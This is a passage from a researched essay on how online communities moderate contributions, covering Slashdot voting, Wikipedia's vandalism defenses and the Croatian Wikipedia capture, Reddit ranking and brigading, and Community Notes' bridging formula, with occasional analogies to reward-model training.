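The votes sorted comments, and they might also have taught people to write better comments. Lampe and Johnston followed 11,079 new accounts from November and early December 2004 and surveyed 233 of the users. Only 16% of the new users posted anything, and more than half of those posted just once.

Users who got a down-vote on their first comment returned after a median of 50 minutes, compared with 4.2 hours for those who got an up-vote and 9.8 hours for those who got no vote. Some down-voted users may have wanted to redeem themselves, and others may have been trolls enjoying the reaction. Once Lampe and Johnston accounted for how much people read the site, neither votes nor replies predicted whether someone would post a second comment at all.

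People whose first comment was voted down tended to score higher on their second, while those whose first was voted up tended to score lower. Lampe and Johnston think that first scores were partly luck, so unusually high and low ones both moved back toward the average. If so, the higher scores after a down-vote may not show that people learned from it. Lampe and Johnston also worry that an undeserved down-vote could drive away a newcomer who would have done well.

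New members rated their ability to write a high-scoring comment at 3.66 out of 5 on average, but these ratings had almost no relationship to the scores they later received. Lampe and Johnston do not claim that feedback caused any of the behavior they saw. Some of the "new" members had probably been reading Slashdot without an account for years.

### A smaller site and a more divisive subject

Barrapunto was a Spanish site modeled on Slashdot, with the same karma, votes and meta-moderation. *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot* (Navarro and Simon, 2008) compared two months of Barrapunto's records with Lampe and Resnick's figures for Slashdot. About 2% of registered users moderated on each site, but on Barrapunto that came to only 599 people, who voted on 18% of comments. Only 8% of Barrapunto's commenters also meta-moderated, compared with 31% on Slashdot.

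Navarro and Simon conclude that a medium-sized community may use such a system badly. A typical Barrapunto story had 21 comments, few enough to read without help. Moderators were mainly needed to remove the worst comments, but they used most of their votes for praise. Navarro and Simon's claim that Barrapunto's moderators were more active than Slashdot's is doubtful because it compares Barrapunto's average of 8.8 votes per person with Slashdot's median of 7. Slashdot's average was 13.

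Karma kept trolls from voting much on Barrapunto. Users with negative karma wrote an average of 17 comments each but cast fewer than one vote. Almost all of the moderators (97%) also wrote comments, compared with 68% on Slashdot, so the smaller site had hardly any moderators who voted without commenting, a group that did much of the judging on Slashdot.

Lampe, Zube and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing civility*, studied whether Slashdot's methods could cope with politics, where people arrive already divided. They found that people posted and moderated differently in the site's political forum than in its other discussions, but they conclude that large, lively debates can remain civil when users have tools to enforce civility norms. The comparison is good evidence that Slashdot's moderation system could handle a harder subject. Although they call the study a natural experiment, it is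 much weaker evidence about how people would have behaved without the system, because political and technical discussions were both moderated by it.

### Agreement about quality, or shared taste

The 92% agreement is the most impressive result from Slashdot, but also the hardest to interpret. Meta-moderators might have agreed with moderators because both could recognize a good comment, or because both shared the tastes of Slashdot readers. The reason hardly matters for spam and junk, but it matters a lot for comments that are well argued but unpopular, or popular but wrong.

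The design of the system probably pushed agreement up. Meta-moderators saw the label before they gave their own opinion, so they were approving a decision more than making one. Moderators who often disagreed with the majority could lose their votes. People qualified to moderate by writing comments that earlier moderators liked, a chain that goes back to the 25 contributors Malda picked in 1998. Each of these rules helped keep vandals out, but together they could also have kept out people with different tastes without lowering the agreement rate.

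Slashdot's users mostly believed they were judging quality. The new members in Lampe and Johnston's survey strongly agreed that moderation should promote well-written comments (4.24 out of 5) and rejected using it to support particular viewpoints (1.96). They were probably sincere, but people easily find an argument better written when they agree with it. One Slashdot reader complained that early comments got points just for sounding confident, and that truly informative ones came too late. Malda replied that moderators should check links and skip comments whose facts they couldn't judge, but the software didn't require them to do either.

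Lampe and Resnick suggest asking a random sample of users what scores various comments deserved and comparing their answers with the actual scores. This would show whether the moderators represented the wider readership, but checking whether the comments were correct would take experts from outside the site. Similarly, a reward model trained on Slashdot's votes could predict them very accurately and still have learned only what Slashdot's readers liked.

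Malda seems to have been comfortable running the site according to a particular taste. In 2006 Slashdot began letting all logged-in users attach tags to stories, partly to help the editors choose what to publish. Stevenson reports that the software gave each user's tags more weight the more closely they matched the choices of Malda and his editors.

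## Wikipedia: making damage cheaper to undo than to do

Slashdot could hide a bad comment without affecting the comments around it. On Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, contributors all edit the same version of each article, so a person who replaces a paragraph with an insult spoils the article for every reader until somebody repairs it.

Volunteers do nearly all of Wikipedia's writing and policing. A nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers, but each of the 300 or so language editions picks its own administrators and makes most of its own rules. Most edits appear as soon as someone saves them. This works because reverting an edit, or restoring the earlier version, usually takes less effort than making it.

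### The path of a bad edit

Suppose a visitor without an account deletes a paragraph about a politician and types an insult in its place. Readers can see the insult immediately, but the software keeps the old version. Every article has a public history that shows who made each edit, when, and what changed. Editors can often undo one bad edit and keep the good ones that came later. It is much harder to undo the effect of a bad rating once a model has learned from it.

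A program is usually the first to respond to vandalism. ClueBot NG uses machine learning to estimate how likely an edit is to be vandalism, and reverts it if the estimate passes a threshold. In 2012 it was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, 2012). A volunteer built the first such bot in 2006, after a group of vandals inserted the name of the cartoon character Squidward all over the encyclopedia. Early bots caused arguments by reverting people who had done nothing wrong, so their developers became cautious, and ClueBot NG catches only the most blatant vandalism.

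Other software helps people decide which of the remaining edits to check. In 2015 the Foundation introduced a scoring service called ORES, which estimated separately whether an edit was damaging and whether its author had meant well. Vandals and clumsy beginners can both damage an article, but only the beginners are worth teaching. The Foundation has since moved this work to a newer service, Lift Wing, with models that estimate how likely someone is to revert an edit.

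Volunteers called patrollers watch the list of recent changes. Many use Huggle, a program that shows them one suspicious edit after another and lets them revert each with a click. Other editors keep watchlists of articles they care about. An editor who knows the subject may notice a wrong date that a patroller would miss, but an obscure article may not be on anyone's watchlist.

If the visitor keeps posting insults, editors leave increasingly stern warnings, and eventually an administrator can block the account or internet address. When many people attack the same article, an administrator can protect it so that only established users can edit it, or hold newcomers' changes until an experienced editor approves them. Approval in advance keeps vandalism away from readers but also delays honest contributors. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) found that review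 before publication made newcomers to English Wikipedia less productive.

A blocked person can come back with a new account, which Wikipedians call a sockpuppet. To judge whether two accounts belong to the same person, they look for public clues such as a shared turn of phrase. A few trusted volunteers called checkusers can also see private server data, including internet addresses. Everyone else has to take their word for what the data contain.

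### What happened when the bot stopped

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG broke down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated the breakdowns as natural experiments. Without the bot, edits took almost twice as long to revert overall. A smaller share of edits was reverted during the outages, but editors eventually removed the ones they had missed.

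The bot therefore sped up the cleanup, but Wikipedia didn't depend on it completely. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that other people and programs did its work when it was down, but much more slowly. Four short breakdowns can't show whether the volunteers would have kept this up for a year.

Reverting was as easy on the *Los Angeles Times*'s short-lived "wikitorial" about the Iraq War as on Wikipedia, but the page had no regulars who had been watching it for years and no established volunteers to patrol it overnight. Its readers also had no common aim. Wikipedians who disagree about a war can at least agree to describe both positions, whereas an editorial normally has to argue for one.

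Even a large community can only revert what it notices. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied Wikipedia hoaxes, which are articles about things someone made up. Editors caught most of them quickly, but a few survived for a long time and were cited by other websites. People asked to pick the hoax from a pair of articles were right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used clues such as links from other articles and the creator's editing record was right 86% of the time.

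Wikipedia's advantage over vandals is therefore greatest when the damage is obvious. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) points out that quick-revert tools aren't enough against subtle attacks, and that defending a project can take far more work than attacking it.

### The cost to good newcomers

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. One possible explanation was that newcomers had become worse, in which case more reverts would mean the system was working. To test this, Halfaker and colleagues took 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers judged each person's first session of edits without knowing when it had happened.

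In early 2006 about 80% of newcomers were at least trying to help, and this share stayed roughly the same afterward. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover.

Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, having an edit reverted in their first session reduced the odds of staying by about 40%, after adjusting for factors such as how much they had edited. Reverts made with tools such as Huggle appeared to do considerably more harm, but that estimate is very imprecise and barely statistically significant.

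Reverts can't explain the whole decline, though. Even if every well-meaning newcomer with a reverted edit had left in 2007, the share who stayed would have fallen only to about 21%. Other newcomers had articles deleted, which reduced their odds of staying even more than a revert did. The team's analysis also shows a year-to-year decline that none of these factors explains.

Newcomers who wanted to know what they had done wrong often got no answer. By custom, a person whose edit has been reverted raises the matter on the article's talk page and discusses it with the editor who reverted it. Editors who had reverted a newcomer by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, which adds extra buttons to the ordinary website, replied 53% of the time on average, but Huggle users replied only 7% of the time. Huggle may attract people who dislike discussion, so the software may not explain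 the whole gap. The major bots couldn't reply at all, but 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with one.

The newcomers had little chance of changing the rules either. Editors accepted 27 of the 217 policies proposed in 2005. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals, and newer editors were more likely than veterans to have their changes to existing policies reverted.

A developer who throws out suspicious ratings could make the same mistake with honest but unusual users. The mistake would be harder to discover, because people don't find out that a company has ignored their ratings, so they have no reason to complain.

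### The cost of requiring accounts

By some estimates, people without accounts commit as much as 97% of the vandalism on Wikipedia, and editors have often proposed making everyone register. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) tested the idea on wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Most of these wikis cover hobbies such as video games and television shows, and 136 of them had suddenly stopped accepting edits from people without accounts, usually at the administrators' request. Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before the change with the eight weeks after, allowing for each wiki's own trend.

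| Weekly activity on a typical wiki | Accounts optional | Accounts required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts making their first edit | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The requirement prevented about 34 bad edits a week, but the wiki also lost about 208 edits that would have stayed, or about six for every bad edit prevented. Some of the lost edits must have been repairs that were no longer needed. But preventing 34 bad edits would have saved at most 34 repairs, so this explains only a small part of the loss.

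People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, even though they had no need to register. Hill and Shaw suggest that unregistered visitors had been giving them things to respond to, such as half-finished additions to improve.

Individual wikis varied widely around these averages. Lasting edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50, and more wikis lost new editors than gained them, so a minority with large gains probably produced the 22% increase. Administrators also chose when to make the change, and may have done so during an unusual period. There was no comparison group of similar wikis that stayed open.

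*Value of IP Editing* describes a Wikimedia experiment that found a similar tradeoff without forcing anyone to register. Asking people to create an account before they edited tripled registrations compared with asking them afterward, but it reduced overall productivity by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. Making it clearer that registration was optional reduced the loss to 15%.

### Croatian Wikipedia: capture by the administrators

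From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language edition and used it to promote the views of the Croatian far right. The Wikimedia Foundation later asked an outside expert to investigate and published the result in June 2021 as *The Case of the Croatian Wikipedia*, which describes what happened as "project capture." Smallbones (2021) summarized the assessment for the volunteers' newspaper, the *Signpost*, in *Croatian Wikipedia*. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out why only the Croatian one had been captured.

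Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but each language has had its own Wikipedia since 2002 or 2003, alongside an older Serbo-Croatian edition that still exists. The assessment argues that having separate editions let editors sort themselves by political opinion, so each edition lost some of the disagreement that usually pushes people toward a neutral article.

The founders of the Croatian edition became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat, a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another set up private chat channels where the group could agree on its positions before presenting them in public. He also installed friends as administrators and checkusers. One checkuser eventually fabricated data to try to prove his innocence, according to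 an interviewee who had worked on misconduct cases across Wikipedia.

The effects were easy to see in articles about the Second World War. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions all called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave Holocaust deniers' much lower victim estimates the same weight as historians' figures.

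The group did this with the same tools that other editions use against vandals. Administrators monitored recent changes for edits on subjects such as gay rights, then repeatedly deleted them over points of language or style. They reverted and blocked their critics. When one editor pointed out the far-right bias, an administrator blocked that editor under a rule against hate speech.

Local rules offered the critics little protection. The Croatian edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators didn't explain how to remove an administrator. The group also used sockpuppets to rig elections, and its friends had the power to decide which accounts were sockpuppets.

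Editors had started complaining about this in about 2007. According to Wikipedia's article *Croatian Wikipedia*, the newspaper *Jutarnji list* put the story on its front page on September 11, 2013, and two days later the education minister, Željko Jovanović, told students to avoid the site. The administrators kept control for another seven years. Anyone could read the edit history, but as on Usenet, the people who could see the abuse had no power to stop it.

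In November 2020, volunteers from across Wikipedia's editions stepped in and banned Kubura, an administrator of the Croatian edition, from all of them. One participant said Kubura had an "army of socks" (extra accounts secretly run by the same person), and The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that these accounts had manipulated discussions and elections. Other administrators lost their positions, and new ones replaced them.

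Volunteers did most of this. Earlier attempts through the same global process had failed, which the assessment called a "significant weakness" in how the whole movement governs itself. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks." The assessment recommended choosing administrators jointly with the neighboring editions, and perhaps merging with the Serbo-Croatian one. It also warned that the banned administrators could return under new names.

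Serbian Wikipedia was an equally attractive target because it had a large audience and many nationalist readers. Kharazian and colleagues think it avoided a takeover because it shared power early and then limited that power with written rules. One founder offered administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. This produced a large, politically mixed group that no faction could take over, despite the apparent risk of brigading. The edition also had rules for removing administrators and limited voting in elections to accounts that were at least three months old and recently active. A local nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia, attracted further outside attention.

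This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two editions and on people's memories of events up to 18 years earlier. The account of Serbian openness comes largely from one of the founders who helped create that openness. The Record also reports that the Foundation's assessment pointed to possible far-right editing on the Serbian edition, so that edition may have avoided a takeover but not the bias. Volunteers have reported abuses like the Croatian edition's on several other Wikipedias, including the Azerbaijani one, where administrators allegedly misused blocks and made decisions in private chat groups.

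### AI-written text

Language models have made it much easier to produce damage that takes a long time to find. A model can write a plausible article with footnotes in seconds, but an editor has to open the sources to check whether it is true. For example, AI-written paragraphs in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited a German work and a French one. Both existed, but the French one was about a different creature. This example comes from 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that volunteers started in 2023.

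The rules became stricter in stages. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 by the nonprofit Wiki Education, says English Wikipedia had by then prohibited AI-generated images and AI use in talk page discussions, and had adopted a guideline against generating new articles with language models. Wiki Education's staff had been finding more and more signs of AI in the work of new editors they were training, such as bold text and bulleted lists in odd places.

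On March 20, 2026, editors extended the rule to existing articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion, and ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the result as 40 to 2. People may still use a language model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided it adds no content, or to help translate an article. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that administrative reports increasingly concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed."

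To enforce the ban on AI-written text, somebody has to recognize it. Detection programs make mistakes, and a high score from one isn't enough to delete an article under the fast-track procedure. *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* reports that, under the new policy, editors also need more than stylistic signs before they restrict someone's editing, because some people naturally write like a language model.

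Following the cleanup guide that 林 describes therefore takes a lot of reading. A volunteer checks whether a suspicious sentence is supported by its source, then looks through the same person's other recent additions. Someone who has pasted in one invented claim may well have pasted in more. The guide then recommends talking to the editor, who may not know the rules. A volunteer who can't finish the job alone can ask for help on a public noticeboard.

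## Reddit and other forums ranked by votes

Reddit, which opened in 2005, consists of many thousands of communities called subreddits, such as r/science, each with its own topic and rules. Users post links or text, comment on them, and vote posts and comments up or down. When they disagree, they mostly just vote, whereas Wikipedians usually discuss a disputed edit. Slashdot gave a few votes at a time to people it had screened, but anyone with a Reddit account can vote on as many items as they like, once each.

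### How votes become a ranking

A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Ranking by score alone would leave old favorites at the top forever, so Reddit's "hot" ranking also considers age. In the version that Reddit published with its source code in 2008, a post with a positive score *s*, submitted *t* seconds after a fixed starting date, had the rank value

log₁₀(s) + t / 45,000

The logarithm is 1 for a score of 10 and 2 for a score of 100. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 10 points ties with a 100-point post that is 12.5 hours older. A new post starts with one point, so the first nine upvotes lift it as far as the next ninety. This gives early voters a lot of influence.

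Comments compete only with other replies to the same post or comment. Popular Reddit posts often had thousands of comments, but the site showed only the top 200 by default (Glenski and Weninger, 2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*), so most readers never saw the rest.

### Moderators, filters and secret countermeasures

Each subreddit has volunteer moderators who can remove posts and ban users. Paid employees, called admins, rank above them and handle sitewide rules. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) cites Reddit's count of 167.2 million removals in the first half of 2023, 49.5% of them by volunteers.

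Moderators use AutoModerator, a program that applies rules they write, such as holding any post that contains a certain phrase. Held posts and users' complaints go into a queue for a person to check. Many subreddits also use AutoModerator to block posts from accounts that are a few days old or have little karma, which on Reddit comes from ordinary users' votes. As on Slashdot, anyone planning to use fake accounts has to prepare them in advance. These limits also delay honest newcomers, and they don't apply to votes, which AutoModerator can't block.

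Only Reddit itself can deal with false votes. It forbids people to vote from several accounts or organize others to vote, and it can ignore suspicious votes without telling the voter. It also used to "fuzz" votes by displaying inaccurate totals of upvotes and downvotes while keeping the difference between them correct. This made it harder for spammers to check whether their votes had counted. Reddit later stopped showing the totals, and now says its rankings are accurate even when the displayed scores may not be.

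These defenses can miss automated voting, and people also use them to harass others. Glenski and Weninger ran automated voting accounts on Reddit for five months, and their periodic checks found no sign that Reddit had blocked the accounts. They think this was because the accounts voted at random instead of favoring a topic or an author. Tabassum and colleagues read 115 discussions among moderators and found complaints that harassers misused the tools for reporting abuse and contacting moderators. Moderators tend to bring their hardest cases to these discussions, so the sample doesn't show how common such misuse is.

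### How a brigade works

On Digg, an older rival of Reddit, users could "digg" a story to promote it or "bury" it. Enough buries removed a new story from the queue before it could reach the front page. In August 2010 the news site AlterNet published an investigation of the Digg Patriots, a group of conservative users who shared links on a private mailing list so that other members could bury the stories. Few people looked at new stories, so a small group that acted quickly could outvote everyone else who had seen a story. Digg temporarily removed the bury button in a redesign later that month.

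Raids between subreddits often begin with a public link. In one case, a user of r/conspiracy linked to a discussion in r/Documentaries and called the people there "brainwashed idiots" for rejecting a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks. Several members of r/conspiracy followed the link and left angry comments.

In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) searched 40 months of Reddit data, covering 36,000 communities, for raids by one community on another. They found 137,113 links from one community to a post in another, and compared each linked discussion with a similar one nearby that had no link. In 22,075 cases, the link brought in more commenters from the linking community than normal growth would explain. A program classified 1,809 of these links as hostile.

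Less than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the hostile cases. They mostly targeted communities with similar interests but different opinions. The people who posted the links were more active in their own community than comparable members, while those who joined the raid were less active. Moderators removed about 20% of the comments in raided discussions, compared with under 1% in similar discussions that weren't raided. The raiders ignored most members of the targeted community and ganged up on a few.

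Over the following month, the locals involved became less active in their own community and the raiders became more active there. If this happened often enough, it could amount to capture. Where locals stayed active, they had replied to the raiders more often and more angrily. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fighting back may work better than ignoring a raid, but the people who argued may simply have been the ones already determined to stay.

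These findings are observational, and the program that identified hostile links was only 80% accurate. Kumar and colleagues counted comments because Reddit doesn't publish who cast which vote, so their data would miss someone who followed a link, downvoted twenty comments and left. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018), which used a different measure of conflict, found that 77.2% of conflicts went both ways and that most of those involving large subreddits were minor. The two results are compatible because a community can retaliate without having started the conflict.

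Reddit can often trace a raid to a link in a particular subreddit and act against the few communities that start most raids. A chatbot's developer sees the ratings but usually doesn't see where people organized to submit them.

### Experiments with a single planted vote

Nobody could tell from Slashdot's logs whether existing scores swayed the moderators, since they may have raised a high-scoring comment further simply because it was good. To find out, somebody had to change scores at random.

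In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly assigned 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit to receive one upvote, one downvote or nothing over five months. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. The site didn't rank comments by score, so the planted vote must have influenced people through the score itself rather than by making the comment easier to find.

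Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that the effect came from the planted votes attracting a different kind of voter, and that at least part of it came from people changing their opinions. Upvotes led to more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun."

Glenski and Weninger then tested planted votes on Reddit itself, using 93,019 posts and, separately, either 96,486 or 128,316 comments (they report both figures). For each post or comment, their program voted up, voted down or did nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour, and recorded the score four days later. The table shows how the average final score changed.

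| Where the vote was planted | After one upvote | After one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear change | −37% |

On the unnamed site, a planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also corrective upvotes that cancelled them out. On Reddit, upvotes did not offset the effect of the planted downvote. One possible reason is that friends did some of the correcting on the first site, whereas Reddit users are mostly strangers to one another. A downvoted comment on Reddit also moves down the page, so fewer people see it and can counter the downvote. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

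Because the votes were random, these experiments are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the raid data. The percentages are less certain for Reddit, where a few very popular items strongly affect the average. The experiments also don't show what fifty coordinated votes would do, since later votes in a brigade may matter much less than the first.

Hiding scores is one way to reduce herding. A commenter on MetaFilter (2013) pointed out that Reddit can hide a comment's score for a set time after it is posted. Chatbot users already give thumbs-up ratings without seeing how others rated the same response.

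### What authors do after a downvote

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) tested whether votes taught people to write better comments, using 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four sites: CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site allkpop. They couldn't assign votes at random, so they trained a program to estimate a comment's quality from its text. They then paired commenters with similar earlier records who had written comments of equal estimated quality, where one comment was popular and the other unpopular.

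The downvoted authors wrote worse in their next three comments, while the upvoted authors showed no consistent change. Authors posted about 30% more often after an unpopular comment and 20% more often after a popular one, but 15% less often after a comment that nobody voted on. They also downvoted other people more in the week after an unpopular comment. Cheng and colleagues conclude that ignoring bad contributors might work better than punishing them.

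The matching is the weak point, because the program's quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the votes comments received. If the program missed sarcasm or an insult, some of the comments it treated as equal differed in quality, and the downvoted authors may already have been getting angrier.

*What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer study by Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram that came closer to an experiment. They followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and relied on people's habit of noticing the first digit of a number. A two-point fall in karma from 101 to 99 looks worse than one from 102 to 100. Users who had the more noticeable drop posted more afterward, apparently until they had earned back the karma they lost.

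The team also found that when an intensely worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time they wrote about the same topic. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* notes that this result covers only people who returned to the topic. It doesn't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, since a calmer comment can still be poor. Both studies found that downvotes made people post more, so downvoting is an unreliable way to get rid of a troll.

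*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* describes a randomized experiment that gave Reddit's Gold Award anonymously to posts by 905 users. Recipients, especially new users, wrote longer posts and posted more often. They also stuck more closely to what they had done before. A community would want that from its best members, but not from someone who won the award for a low-effort joke.

### How r/NoSleep absorbed a surge of newcomers

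The moderator of Hacker News, a vote-ranked site popular with programmers, wrote in 2024 that poor comments from "otherwise good users" were much harder to deal with than spam, as quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged "moderation"*. A sudden influx of newcomers brings many such comments, as Usenet's regulars found during Eternal September.

On r/NoSleep, people post horror stories and everyone has to treat them as true. Even praising a "nice story" breaks the rules. On May 7, 2014, Reddit began subscribing every new user to the forum automatically. The forum grew from about 240,000 subscribers at the time to more than two million a year later, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an "Eternal September"*.

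Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 participants, who mostly thought the community had come through well. They credited three things:

- About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and used a private subreddit to agree on what to do. They also recruited more moderators.
- Ordinary members downvoted comments that broke the rules until Reddit hid them, and reported them to the moderators.
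- AutoModerator caught simple violations, a reminder of the rules appeared in the comment box, and nobody could post more than one story every 24 hours.

Usenet's regulars had no comparable way to remove or slow down posts. But when NoSleep's moderators banned supernatural stories after the surge, their strictness annoyed experienced writers who could make such stories believable, and one writer said he now contributed less. Kiene and colleagues found only one former member to interview, so they may have missed the people who disliked the changes most.

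Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) checked the pattern in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, using 45 million comments from ten subreddits, including NoSleep, that Reddit had promoted in the same way. Average comment scores fell by about 0.35 points in the first six months, then rose to 0.30 points above their earlier level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments.

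Reddit's admins chose when to promote each subreddit, which makes this evidence more convincing than a study of communities that grew because they were already doing well. Still, a larger audience can raise scores just by casting more votes. The subscriber counts also overstate the challenge of growth. After an initial jump, the number of people commenting on NoSleep each month grew by only 8% over the next year, since many of its new subscribers had never chosen to join.

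### Which moderators people value

In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues used language models to find and classify 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments about moderators, written between January 2020 and June 2021. Negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one.

Moderators were more popular in small communities and in those where each moderator had less to handle. New moderators improved opinions of moderators most when they had been active members before their appointment and stayed active afterward. In most kinds of community, removing an extra 3% of all content was associated with a 9-percentage-point rise in the share of negative remarks about moderators. News communities were an exception, perhaps because their readers care more about keeping out false or irrelevant stories.

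Weld and colleagues adjusted for the size and topic of each community, but they couldn't assign moderators at random, and their classifier was right only 72% of the time. Popularity is also an imperfect measure of good moderation. The higher scores in Lin and colleagues' heavily moderated months suggest that people may enjoy heavily moderated discussions even while complaining about the moderators.

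### Membership applications written by machines

Kyle Kingsbury helps run a server for about 600 queer leather enthusiasts on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers. To help moderators recognize real members, applicants write a sentence or two about their connection to the community. In almost six years, this test had let in only a handful of spammers.

Kingsbury's *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (2025) describes an account named "mrfr" that applied to join Kingsbury's server. The application gave a plausible description of the account's interests and mentioned the importance of consent. Kingsbury thought the wording sounded slightly like a language model's, but approved it because real applicants sometimes write that way too. A few hours later, the account posted an advertisement for a market research report on graphene batteries. Accounts with the same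 name had applied to other servers, including one with only seven users, with text tailored to each.

Kingsbury strongly suspects an automated campaign, because no human spammer would spend time researching such tiny communities. The evidence is circumstantial. Administrators easily spotted this campaign once they compared notes, because the accounts shared a name and linked to the same company, but a more careful spammer could change both. The fediversereport account later said that AI bots were overwhelming sign-up applications across such servers, but gave no figures.

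The application had worked because writing one took a person a few minutes, which was too much effort for a spammer to spend on 600 readers. Karma minimums on Reddit also depend on effort. If a program can write comments that people upvote, it can earn the required karma and then vote or post from an account that looks like any other.

Rejecting everyone who sounds like a machine would also shut out real people, some of whom have few other places to go. Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person, but this would exclude those who are isolated or hiding their sexuality. In a reply to the post, Tim Bray said his server charges $50 a year, which he doubts any spammer could afford.

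## Community Notes: requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Reddit counts an upvote the same way no matter who casts it, so a large enough faction can push a post to the top on its own. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note publicly, below the post, only if contributors with different viewpoints found it helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

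### Why a majority vote wasn't enough

Twitter launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a note could earn the "helpful" label with three ratings if half were favorable. Poynter (2021) reported that on February 17 Twitter began requiring five ratings, with at least 84% favorable.

Even an 84% supermajority can come from one side. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains that contributors mostly rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally, so an author's followers were especially likely to rate notes on that author's posts. If nearly all the raters belong to one political camp, a supermajority shows only that people in that camp agree with each other. Outside researchers also warned that a coordinated group could exploit the rule.

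### How the formula separates quality from viewpoint

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the supermajority with a formula that predicts every rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Leniency is how readily a rater calls notes helpful in general. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ.

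The software searches for the numbers that reproduce the recorded ratings with the least error, much as training a reward model finds scores that fit people's choices. It receives no data on anyone's politics, but on X the viewpoint number follows politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

X displays a note if its quality score is high enough. The threshold was 0.40 in 2022, and *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) still gives that figure.

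Suppose a blue camp has a viewpoint of −1 and a red camp has +1, and the overall mean plus each rater's leniency is 0.3. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 from the blue camp.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from 90 blue raters | 90 | 81 |
| Helpful ratings from 10 red raters | 0 | 9 |
| Total helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's quality | 0.2 | 0.6 |

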